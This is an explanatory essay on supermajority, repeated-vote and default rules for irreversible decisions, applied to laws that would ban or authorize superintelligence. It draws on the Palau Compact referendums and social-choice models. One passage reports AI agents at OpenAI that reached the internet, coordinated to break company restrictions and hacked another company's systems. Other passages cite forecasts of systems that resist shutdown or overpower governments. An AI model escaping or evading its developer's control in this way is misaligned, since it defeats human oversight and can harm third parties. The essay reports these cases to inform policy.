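# Supermajorities, repeated votes and intervening elections for irreversible decisions, and their use in authorizing superintelligence

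## Why some decisions are made harder to take

Legislatures pass most laws by simple majority, which means that more members vote for a bill than against it on one day. Many constitutions require more than that for a few kinds of decision, usually amendments to the constitution itself and, in some countries, the transfer of powers to an international body. The stricter rule may require a larger share of the votes, a second vote months or years later, or the agreement of somebody outside the chamber.

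Suppose a law forbids anyone to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a government introduces a bill to allow it. The legislature would then hold an authorization vote, which is a vote to permit something the law otherwise forbids. Should an ordinary majority on a single day be enough to pass the bill?

In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported. If such a ban passes, someone will eventually want to lift it, and the rule for lifting it will matter about as much as the ban itself.

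There is a respectable case for deciding by ordinary majority, which gives every member's vote the same weight and favours neither side. Any stricter rule lets a minority stop what most members want, and the minority may be wrong. So anyone who proposes a stricter rule has to name the mistake it would prevent and show that an ordinary majority would be likely to make it.

### What counts as a majority

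"Majority" has several meanings in legislative rules, and they differ more than they sound. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, is a convenient example because it has a single chamber of 349 seats. On 21 October 2025 its members voted on whether to hold a referendum on a pending constitutional amendment. 70 voted yes, 257 no, and 22 were absent (Riksdag, 2025).

A simple majority means more votes for than against among those voting. With 22 members away, 327 voted, so 164 votes would have made a simple majority. If only 250 members vote, 126 votes are enough, which is 36% of the seats.

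A majority of all members means more than half of all seats. In the Riksdag that is 175 votes, however many members attend. Absence and abstention therefore have the same effect as a vote against, so the supporters of a measure have to make sure their own members are present.

A supermajority is any required share above one half, such as three fifths, two thirds or five sixths. Two thirds of the Riksdag's seats is 233, but if a rule requires only two thirds of those voting, the number needed can be much lower when many members don't vote.

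| Members voting for or against | Simple majority | Two thirds of those voting | Majority of all members | Two thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 175 | 233 | 175 | 233 |
| 327 | 164 | 218 | 175 | 233 |
| 250 | 126 | 167 | 175 | 233 |

The bottom row shows that a two-thirds majority of those voting can require fewer votes than a bare majority of all members. With 250 members voting, the first takes 167 votes and the second takes 175. The same thing happens whenever 261 members or fewer vote. A drafter who requires "a two-thirds majority" without saying of what may therefore set a weaker rule than one who requires "more than half of all members", although nearly every reader would think it stronger.

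Each threshold also creates a veto. If a measure needs 233 votes out of 349, 117 members can block it, even by staying away. One third of the Riksdag can also force a referendum on a constitutional amendment. In October 2025 that would have taken 117 yes votes, but only 70 members voted for a referendum. The amendment at issue would raise the threshold for later amendments from half of all members to two thirds at the second of Sweden's two votes.

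### Five devices and the mistakes they address

A larger majority is only one of the ways to make a decision harder. Five devices recur, and they guard against different mistakes.

A supermajority requirement guards against narrow wins, in which a measure would have failed if a few members had been ill or a few districts had voted differently. It also requires support from outside the governing party or coalition, unless that party or coalition is very large. It does not prevent hasty decisions, because frightened legislators can reach a two-thirds majority in an afternoon.

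Under a two-vote rule, the legislature must pass the same measure twice before it takes effect. The time between the votes lets members read the measure and opponents organise. Some constitutions also require an intervening election, a general election held between the two votes, so that a measure takes effect only if it still has a majority after the election.

In a legislature with two chambers, a rule can require bicameral concurrence, meaning that both chambers must approve the same text. This guards against mistakes by one chamber. The second has its own committees and members chosen in a different way, so it may notice what the first missed, though this is less likely if the same party controls both.

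A referendum puts the measure directly to voters, which guards against passing it without public consent. Legislators can agree, across parties and by wide margins, on something that most of the public does not want. An election is a less precise check on this because voters choose between parties on many issues at once.

A sunset clause makes a law or permission lapse on a set date unless the legislature votes to reauthorize it. This guards against permanence by requiring those who want to continue to find a majority again. The clause does not make the first vote harder, and may make it easier, because undecided legislators can tell themselves that the measure is temporary.

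Supermajorities and delays guard against different dangers, as two imaginary votes in the Riksdag show. In the first, a government learns from intelligence that a rival state is close to building superintelligence, panics, and within a week pushes through a bill permitting its development by 300 votes to 49. No supermajority rule in common use would stop the bill, but a compulsory delay might. In the second, members study a similar bill for three years and pass it by 168 to 165. More delay would add little, but any supermajority requirement would block the bill, as would requiring a majority of all 349 members. The choice of rule should therefore depend on whether its designers expect panic or a close and bitter split.

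Each of these devices can also stop or slow a measure that deserved to pass, and for ordinary legislation this drawback usually outweighs the benefit.

### Hard to repeal and impossible to undo

People call a decision irreversible in two senses, and arguments about voting rules often slide from one to the other.

A decision is legally irreversible, or nearly so, when later legislators cannot easily repeal it. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for protecting a rule so that a later simple majority cannot repeal or ignore it. A decision is irreversible in practice when its effects last even if the law changes.

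How hard a law is to repeal doesn't determine whether its effects can be reversed. A constitution might fix the voting age at 18 and require two thirds of parliament to change it. That rule is hard to change, but once parliament changes it, the next election runs under the new age. If an ordinary statute lets a company clear an ancient forest, any majority can repeal it the following month, but the repeal won't restore what the company has already cleared.

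Most amendment rules address legal irreversibility. The rough reasoning is that a constitutional amendment binds future legislatures, which will find it hard to undo, so the present legislature should not be able to pass it too easily. A country that regrets an amendment can normally remove it by the same procedure it used to adopt it.

Authorizing superintelligence would raise the problem of practical irreversibility. The permission could be an ordinary law, open to repeal on any sitting day, but repeal might not bring back a world without the system. Sobel's bill, as Common Dreams quotes it, defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". A legislature is a state authority, so if a system met that definition, legislators who regretted their vote could pass a repeal and have no means of enforcing it.

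Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence on how likely this is consists of forecasts by people with positions of their own. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for prohibition, predicts in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that autonomous systems could overpower governments and their security institutions. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in 2026 that humanity may lose control over AI systems that improve themselves without constraint. Wang's warning carries some weight because it criticizes the path his own industry is on, but calling the industry's future product uncontrollable also implies that it is powerful. These forecasts don't give legislators a probability they can rely on, but they do make permanent loss a possibility that a voting rule has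 to allow for. Because no later vote could reverse such a loss, the safeguards have to work before the act.

After the vote, legislators could still stop the project by ordinary repeal while the developer assembled the computing power, trained the system and tested it. Repeal would no longer work after some later point, perhaps when copies of the system had spread or when it could resist being switched off. Legislators might not recognise that point when it came. A sunset clause therefore leaves them a real decision if the permission lapses while the system is still in training, but may not if it lapses later.

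A parliament that votes against authorizing superintelligence this year can vote for it next year, with more knowledge. But refusal can also do permanent harm. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to back a prohibition, as accepting that advances in frontier AI "could unlock solutions to major global challenges". If he is right, some people would die waiting for cures. Another country might also build the system in the meantime, in which case the refusal would have achieved little. Still, in most circumstances a no vote keeps the choice open, while a yes vote may close it once a developer has acted on it. An ordinary majority vote requires the same share of votes for either answer, which is the main reason to doubt that it suits this decision.

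### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a conditional ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

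The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month, and the institute now lists at least 134,015. The signatories include the AI researchers Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Prince Harry also signed, and Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes the end of his note, "There is no second chance", which is a brief statement of practical irreversibility.

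Signatures show that a cause has supporters, but they do not measure public opinion, because signatories select themselves. To measure it, the institute ran a national poll in the United States. Hardin, writing for the institute, reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because a person can decline to endorse the status quo without holding any view on a race. The 64% figure is more useful, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for that answer.

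Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but as a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the prohibition is meant to end if developers can satisfy the conditions, and somebody will have to decide whether they have. The Statement contains no voting procedure for that decision. It doesn't name a body to judge whether scientists agree, specify what share of scientists or the public must agree, or mention a legislature. Omitting these details was probably sensible in a text designed to gather signatures from people who agree on little else, but whoever drafts the law will have to settle them.

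Public buy-in is the easier of the two conditions to turn into a rule. The rule could require a referendum, an election fought partly on the issue, or a large majority in a legislature acting for the public. It would also have to set the percentage that counts as "strong." In the institute's poll, 64% support keeping the ban. If the same share of voters later supported lifting it, they would meet a three-fifths requirement but not a two-thirds one. The Statement doesn't indicate whether its signatories would accept that as strong buy-in.

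Scientific consensus is harder, because none of the five devices can establish it. A majority of 233 can be as mistaken as a majority of 175 about whether engineers can control a machine. Delay and a second chamber may improve scrutiny of the claim, but the claim has to come from elsewhere, most likely as an expert finding that the law requires before the legislature may vote. The wording of that finding would matter a good deal. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both of the Statement's conditions but requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where the Statement has "will". Experts might agree to "can" because a method looks promising, but agreeing to "will" would require them to vouch for the people who are going to use it.

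## Defining the act to be authorized and the default

The default is the legal position that continues if a vote fails or if nobody ever holds one. A drafter has to settle it before choosing a percentage, because a supermajority rule makes the default harder to change. The same two-thirds rule can keep superintelligence illegal or keep it unregulated, depending on the law in force when the rule was adopted.

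### A chamber split 58 to 42

Suppose 58 members of a 100-member legislature want one thing, 42 want the opposite, and a rule requires two thirds of all members, or 67 votes.

Suppose a ban on building superintelligence is in force, and lifting it requires two thirds of a 100-member legislature. If 58 members want to lift it, they fall nine votes short and the ban stays. Now suppose there is no ban, and the constitution requires two thirds for any new law on AI. If 58 members want a ban, they also fall nine votes short, and companies carry on building superintelligence.

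| What the 58 want | Ban in force, 67 votes needed to lift it | No ban, 67 votes needed for any new AI law |
|---|---|---|
| To permit superintelligence | The bill to lift the ban fails and the ban stays | Nobody needs a vote and development continues |
| To forbid superintelligence | Nobody needs a vote and the ban stays | The bill to impose a ban fails and development continues |

Within each column the result is the same in both rows, so at this split the default decides the outcome regardless of what the majority wants. In a country without a ban, the principle that "laws on AI should have broad support" therefore protects the developers, even though it sounds cautious.

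The default matters even where a simple majority is enough. Legislatures have crowded agendas, and party leaders avoid votes that divide their own side. A legislature may therefore never vote on the subject, which blocks development if a ban is in force and allows it if not.

Neither Britain nor the United States bans superintelligence, so both currently permit it by default. Sobel's bill in the British parliament, which ControlAI drafted, is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. In the United States, most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, so 42 senators could block a ban that 58 supported. This arrangement, which nobody chose with AI in mind, is close to the right-hand column of the table.

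A drafter who wants a hard rule to guard against hasty permission therefore has to get the ban passed first by the ordinary procedure, then apply the hard rule only to lifting it. Opponents can fairly object that this is lopsided, since 51 members could impose a ban that 66 could not later remove. The argument for the imbalance is that a refusal is usually easier to correct than a permission, but someone who thinks delay is as dangerous as haste has no reason to accept it.

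### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed changing the American default through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

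The bill may not have been formally introduced on the day it was announced. The sponsors' release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, said they had introduced it. But Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) called it "as-yet unnumbered" the same afternoon, and Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in the present Congress, which Republicans control, though several current employees of AI companies had endorsed it.

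*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill's text defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An individual who builds or deploys such a system could go to prison for up to 20 years.

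The wording narrowed during September. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, "match or exceed" had become "exceeds" and "a broad range" had become "most". The first wording would have banned a system that equalled a competent professional at most tasks without surpassing one, but the second would not. Even the narrower version is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which requires superiority at essentially all cognitive tasks.

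The bill also covers more than its own definition. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force, because the sponsors' release cites existing models that hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research as reasons for the bill.

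A wide definition of superintelligence would require authorization votes too often. If a ban covers products that millions of people use, the legislature will have to either exempt them in bulk or vote constantly, and members will soon stop treating a monthly vote as grave. A narrow definition would let a developer avoid a vote by arguing that its system beats humans in slightly fewer than "most" domains. So the law also needs a default for doubtful cases, such as a provision that a disputed system counts as superintelligence until a named body finds otherwise.

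Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI systems. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, counting all the arithmetic in a training run. The leading developers probably passed that threshold as early as 2023, so the pause would cover systems far short of superintelligence. It would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. After that, Stan reports, developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

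The pause would end without another vote in Congress. The timing would depend on how fast an administration hired people and issued rules, and a president who disliked the pause could do both quickly. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would instead keep its moratorium in place until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress did nothing, that moratorium would continue.

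The sponsors' summary and two releases do not describe how the ban on superintelligence itself could be lifted. They call the ban permanent, but in a federal statute "permanent" normally means only that the law has no expiry date. Unless the bill sets a special procedure, a later Congress could repeal the ban like any other law, with a majority in each chamber, the usual 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature. The sponsors may have thought that including a procedure for lifting the ban would weaken it, but leaving one out makes ordinary repeal the easiest way to lift it.

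### Training, internal use, public access and release

"Building superintelligence" covers several acts, which a developer carries out months apart. Authorizing all of them with one vote removes the chance to stop between them.

A training run is the computation that produces the system. It uses a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the result is a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the system. After training, the developer usually uses the system internally for programming, research and designing its successor. The developer may then offer public access, where customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

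| Act | What an order to stop can achieve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Halts the computation; the developer can delete the unfinished weights | What the staff have learned; any copy that somebody stole |
| Internal use | Ends employees' access and shuts down running copies | Software, discoveries and successor systems that the model helped to make |
| Public access | Cuts off every customer at once | Whatever customers already did with it; other models trained on its answers |
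| Release of weights | Ends downloads from the developer | Every copy already downloaded, and every copy of those |

Publishing the weights is the one act in the table that no authority can reverse, even when everybody cooperates. A government can order the developer to take the file down, but it cannot find every copy. Theft of the weights has the same effect and can happen without an authorization vote, so permitting training also means permitting the creation of something worth stealing.

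Public access to a system is technically easy to withdraw, but it may be harder politically. Once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on the system, switching it off itself causes damage, and legislators who have the votes to withdraw it may within days no longer dare to.

All of this assumes that a system stays where its developer put it. According to the September release from Sanders's office, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders and Casar recount the episode to win support for a bill, but OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents escaped control and hacked into another company's systems. The agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI regained control of them, but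 they escaped without anyone deciding to release them. An order to stop has no effect while nobody knows about the escape.

Training a superintelligence is the last of the four acts that legislators can treat as reversible with any confidence, and they should be less confident as the run nears its end. The main authorization vote should therefore take place before training starts. Members voting that early would have to rely on forecasts and the developer's plans, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. Another vote before internal use would let them consider test results, but by then the developer would have spent billions and would be pressing hard for approval.

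Under the Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, the department's future rules for advanced AI would require a company to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Internal use falls between those two points. If a company could run an advanced system internally for a year before seeking final approval, that approval would come too late to prevent a breach like the one at OpenAI. A drafter could close this gap by naming each act separately and stating that permission for one does not extend to the next.

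The trigger for the vote also has to be something an inspector can check before the act. Whether a system beats humans in most domains becomes clear only after training, if then. The size of the planned training run, the number of chips and the developer's stated aim are known beforehand. These measures are crude, because better methods can produce a more capable system from a smaller run, but a vote held only after someone has proved that superintelligence exists would be too late.

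### Nuclear plants, parks and forests

The constitutions of three American states already contain rules of this type for other lasting or hazardous acts, and the default in each is refusal.

Article XI, section 8 of Hawaii's constitution forbids anyone to construct a nuclear fission power plant, or to dispose of radioactive material in the state, without prior approval by a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. For a power plant, the vote must come before construction, long before the reactor produces any waste, which is equivalent to voting before a training run. Hawaii has no nuclear power plant, but this is little evidence of the clause's strength, because a small island grid is a poor market for a large reactor anyway.

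Article 97 of the amendments to the Massachusetts constitution protects land that public bodies have acquired for conservation. Nobody may dispose of such land or put it to another use except under a law that each branch of the legislature passes "by a two thirds vote, taken by yeas and nays", which means that each member's vote is recorded. Because the clause covers a change of use as well as a sale, a town can't keep the title to a park and build a school on it without such a law. The legislature passes laws of this kind many times a year, often for a small strip of land that a town needs for a road or a pipe. Most of them meet little opposition, and two thirds is easy to reach when few people are paying attention. The same could happen to authorization votes on AI if the definition of what needs authorization is wide enough to include everyday products.

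Article XIV of New York's constitution provides that the state's forest preserve, in the Adirondack and Catskill mountains, shall be "forever kept as wild forest lands", and bars the state from selling or leasing the land or cutting the timber. Any exception requires a constitutional amendment, which must be passed by two separately elected legislatures and then approved by a majority of the voters. The exceptions added over the years are specific. Those for ski trails, for example, name the mountains and limit the length and width of the trails. In 2013 voters narrowly approved an exception that let a mining company acquire about 200 acres in exchange for other land. Each exception leaves the general prohibition in place, so the next applicant needs another amendment.

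A mistake about land is less serious than one about superintelligence, because a bad exchange of 200 acres damages only those 200 acres, and the state learns from it before the next proposal. These clauses are useful as models of wording, but unlike Palau's, they have never had to withstand a determined and wealthy opponent.

### Palau's nuclear clause

Palau is a western Pacific island country that the United States administered after the Second World War under a United Nations trusteeship. Its people adopted a constitution in 1979. Article XIII, section 6, in Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* (1981), forbids the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, nuclear power plants and their waste without the approval of at least three fourths of the votes cast in a referendum "submitted on this specific question". Article II sets the same threshold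 for any treaty that would authorize such weapons. For other treaties that delegate major powers such as defence, it requires two thirds of the members of each legislative house and an ordinary majority of voters.

The United States wanted a treaty, the Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would govern itself and receive American money while the United States kept control of defence. American forces include nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, so the Compact needed 75% of the vote. Palauans voted on it eight times.

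| Vote on the Compact | Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | 62% | Short of 75% |
| September 1984 | 67% | Short of 75% |
| February 1986 | 72.5% | Short of 75% |
| December 1986 | 65% | Short of 75% |
| June 1987 | 68% | Short of 75% |
| August 1987 | 73% | Approved under a lowered threshold; the Supreme Court voided the approval |
| February 1990 | 61% | Short of 75% |
| November 1993 | 68% | Approved after the amendment of 1992 |

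The government pressed voters to approve the Compact between attempts. Cultural Survival's *Banning Nuclear Weapons* describes the campaign before the December 1986 vote, which its author observed for the Minority Rights Group while plainly sympathising with the No side. A minister told civil servants to campaign for the Compact, and an education official closed the public schools and required teachers to do the same. The United States provided $275,000 for a three-week campaign and voting period, and most of the money went to the Yes side. American officials warned that a rejection might mean another five or ten years of negotiation, during which Palau's funding would be in doubt. That warning changed the default without changing the constitution, because a No still kept the nuclear ban but now also carried the threat of poverty. A developer or a foreign government could make refusing superintelligence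 expensive in the same way.

In August 1987 President Lazarus Salii's government put to the voters an amendment that would lower the threshold for approving the Compact to a simple majority, and about 73% voted for it. Later that month a similar share approved the Compact. Opponents withdrew a first lawsuit amid threats and violence, then sued again at some personal risk. Their second suit preserved the original threshold. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down the amendment, and with it the approval, because the government had not followed the constitution's procedure.

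The attempt that succeeded followed Article XIV, under which an amendment takes effect if voters approve it at a regular general election by a majority of the votes cast and in at least three fourths of the states. In November 1992, about 62% voted for an amendment that exempted the Compact and later versions of it from the 75% threshold but kept the threshold "for all other purposes". A year later, 68% approved the Compact, and Palau became independent in October 1994.

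Supporters of the Compact won in 1993 because the required share had fallen. Support was lower than in February 1986, when the Compact failed. Across the eight votes, it moved between 61% and 73% with no steady rise.

The 1992 amendment can also be defended. Between six and seven Palauans in ten had wanted the Compact for a decade, and a minority kept them under trusteeship. The amendment was lawful, and winning twelve of sixteen states is not trivial. Yet many of the voters whom Cultural Survival's observer met regarded the 75% rule as a modern form of the consensus by which Palauans had traditionally made decisions. On that view, the amendment gave up something they valued to end an argument. Both accounts can be true, and under either one a 62% vote removed a 75% threshold.

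### Drafting against the same outcome

The words "this specific question" mattered in February 1983, when 62% of voters approved the Compact as a whole but only about 53% said yes to a separate question on nuclear and other hazardous substances. Some people evidently wanted the money and self-government but not the weapons. An authorization of superintelligence could likewise be part of a budget, a trade agreement or a defence bill that members feel obliged to pass. The rule should require a bill that does nothing else and that names the developer, the act and the limits of the permission, as New York's exceptions name the mountain.

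Repeated votes favour whichever side needs to win only once. If each vote has a one-in-ten chance of approving a measure, and the votes are independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* votes is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 57% after eight votes and 88% after twenty. Real votes are not independent, since most voters don't change their minds, and Palau's eight results show how stable opinion can be. But turnout, money and panic vary by chance from one vote to the next, so a measure can pass after earlier failures, and if the act it approves is irreversible, no later vote can undo it.

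A drafter can limit repeated votes by barring a new vote for a fixed number of years after a failure, or until after the next general election. A permanent bar would be a mistake, because the reason for preferring refusal is that legislators can revisit it when they know more. One compromise is to allow an early second attempt only if an independent body certifies that the evidence has changed, though that body would come under heavy pressure to do so.

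The last gap, which the 1992 amendment used, is that a threshold can be lawfully bypassed by an easier route, such as exempting a single case, redefining a term or repealing the underlying ban. The rule therefore has to apply to changes to itself, with at least the same majority and delays, and it has to cover exemptions expressly. If Palau's Article XIV had required three fourths of the votes for any amendment affecting the nuclear clause, the 1992 amendment would have failed with its 62%. Palau would also have stayed under American trusteeship for longer, against the wishes of most of its people, and anyone who adopts the stronger rule has to be willing to accept that kind of result.

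## Choosing the size of the majority

Palau required three fourths of the votes to admit nuclear hazards, and Hawaii requires two thirds in each house of its legislature. Economists and political theorists have tried to work out how large the majority should be. Their answers depend on whether they treat a vote as a defence of the voter's interests or as a judgment about a fact.

### The case for half

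The best-known argument for simple majority is a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two alternatives, in which each member prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. He set four conditions for a voting rule:

- It always produces a definite result, which may be a tie.
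- It treats voters alike, so that if two people swap ballots the result stays the same.
- It treats the alternatives alike, so that if everybody reverses their preference the result reverses too.
- It responds to changes of mind. If the group is tied or already favours an alternative, and one member shifts towards it, that alternative wins.

May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets all four.

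Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that a two-thirds rule still treats voters alike. But the rule fails the third condition, called neutrality, because when a chamber splits 58 to 42, the default wins whichever answer the 58 prefer. A drafter could restore neutrality by requiring 67 votes for either answer, but then a 58 to 42 split would decide nothing and the default would still continue.

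The theorem therefore settles the question for anyone who already thinks that a voting rule should favour neither answer, but it gives no reason to think so. Neutrality is clearly right for choosing the name of a bridge, but it is in dispute when one of the two possible mistakes is permanent.

*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* recounts that Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority is also the best rule when supporters and opponents of a proposal stand to gain and lose in the same way. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) reached a similar conclusion for cases in which each person's gains and losses are independent of everyone else's. They also found cases with correlated preferences in which another rule is better for everyone. Members of one party usually have correlated preferences, so a legislature can't assume that its members' preferences are independent.

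### Harm to the outvoted and the cost of agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will arise or whether they will be on the losing side. This person expects two kinds of cost.

The first cost is the harm that other people's decisions will do to a person, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These costs fall as more people are required to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, since nobody willingly agrees to be harmed. The second is the cost of reaching agreement. It grows slowly at first, because a supporter who demands too much can be replaced by someone else, then climbs steeply near unanimity, because almost every voter's consent is needed and few can be replaced. Buchanan and Tullock include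 in this cost the agreements that people never reach.

If *K* people out of *N* must agree, the best *K* minimizes the sum of expected harm and the burden of bargaining. At that point, requiring one more vote would reduce expected harm by as much as it would add to the burden of bargaining.

This calculation gives no special reason to set the threshold at one half. Buchanan and Tullock thought one half was unlikely to be the best threshold for more than a limited set of decisions. They expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm them. Their example is zoning law in some American cities, which may require nearly all the neighbours to consent before a plot's permitted use can change.

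Superintelligence belongs in Buchanan and Tullock's severe category, but their model fits it imperfectly. Unanimity in a legislature eliminates external costs only for people who have a vote there, which excludes foreigners and future generations. The model also assumes that the people choosing a rule cannot foresee which side of it they will be on. Legislators writing a rule for AI would have a fair idea, because they know which companies want permission and which districts host them. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where a dominant group can predict that it will stay dominant.

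A later economic model, *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, settles the trade-off by setting the required share equal to the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. Suppose proposals typically give nine members in ten a gain of 1 and impose a loss of 50 on the tenth. The average result is a loss of 4.1 per member, and nine in ten do better than that, so the required share is 90%. Such proposals would pass easily by simple majority, even though they leave the group worse off.

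If a superintelligence escaped human control, though, the losses would fall on nearly everyone, including the members who had voted yes, rather than on just a tenth of the members. It would then matter less whether the rule protected the outvoted than whether those who voted yes were right.

### Votes as evidence

Suppose all legislators want to approve the system if it is safe and refuse it if it is dangerous, and disagree only about which it is. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, studied juries this way. In his model, each of *n* members judges correctly with probability *p*, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. How many yes votes should the legislature require?

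Suppose *y* of the *n* members vote yes. If the system is safe, each yes vote had probability *p* and each no vote 1 − *p*. If it is dangerous, the probabilities are reversed. The observed votes are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*y* − *n*) times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. The exponent is the margin of yes votes over no votes. With *p* = 0.6, each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 1.5.

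That evidence has to outweigh the stakes and whatever people knew beforehand. Let *R* be the loss from a false approval divided by the loss from a false refusal, multiplied by the prior odds that the act is bad. If a false approval is 50 times as costly, and danger seems twice as likely as safety before the vote, *R* is 100. Approval has the lower expected loss when (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*y* − *n*) is at least *R*. Taking logarithms and solving for *y* gives the threshold:

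*y* ≥ *n*/2 + ln(*R*) / (2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

When *R* is 1, the second term is zero and half the votes are enough. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives this threshold as a special case of a broader result in which voters differ in skill. Their companion article, *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), examines how the threshold varies with the group's size, ability and initial bias towards the status quo.

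For a legislature of 100 members, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that each member judges correctly | Votes needed if *R* = 100 | Votes needed if *R* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.55 | 62 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 68 |
| 0.7 | 53 | 59 |

These majorities are smaller than most people would guess. At *p* = 0.6, a tenfold increase in *R* adds fewer than three votes, so two people who disagree greatly about the danger may want nearly the same threshold. Disagreement about *p* matters more. If *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the number of votes required at *R* = 1,000,000 rises by 17.

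The surplus over half also stays the same as the chamber grows. In Sweden's Riksdag, with 349 seats and *p* = 0.6, an *R* of 1,000,000 requires 192 votes, or 55%. A two-thirds threshold, or 233 votes, would be right only if *R* were about 4 followed by 20 zeros. This gap is much more likely to mean that the formula overrates legislators than that two thirds is far too strict.

### Fewer judgments than votes

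The flattery is mostly in the assumption of independence. Members of a disciplined party vote as their leaders tell them, so a party's 40 votes may express one judgment. Suppose that 100 members belong to five blocs of equal size, that each bloc judges correctly with probability 0.6, and that the blocs judge independently. Then *n* is 5, and the formula gives:

| Blocs voting yes | Largest *R* at which approval is justified |
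|---|---|
| Three of five | 1.5 |
| Four of five | 3.4 |
| Five of five | 7.6 |

If *R* is 3, approval needs four blocs. If *R* is 100, it would need more than eight, so even a unanimous vote of all five isn't enough. Nitzan and Paroush cover this case in a corollary. When the prior odds and the stakes outweigh everything the advisers could jointly contribute, the best decision is the same whatever they advise, which for a legislature means leaving the ban in place.

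A vote of 100 to 0 can therefore be weaker evidence than a vote of 56 to 44, if five party leaders decided how the 100 voted and the members in the closer vote made up their own minds. The party leaders may not judge independently either. If all five rely on one safety report from the developer, the votes add no evidence beyond that report, and at *R* = 100 the report would have to be right about 99 times in 100.

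Legislators may also lean towards yes. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the earlier results to allow for voters who recognise good proposals more reliably than bad ones. For example, 100 independent members might each approve a safe system with probability 0.9 but reject a dangerous one with probability only 0.3, perhaps because they have heard mainly from its makers. Averaged over the two cases, each member is right 60% of the time, as before. But a dangerous system would now receive 70 yes votes on average, and would clear a two-thirds threshold about three times in four. At *R* = 100, the right threshold is 85 yes votes.

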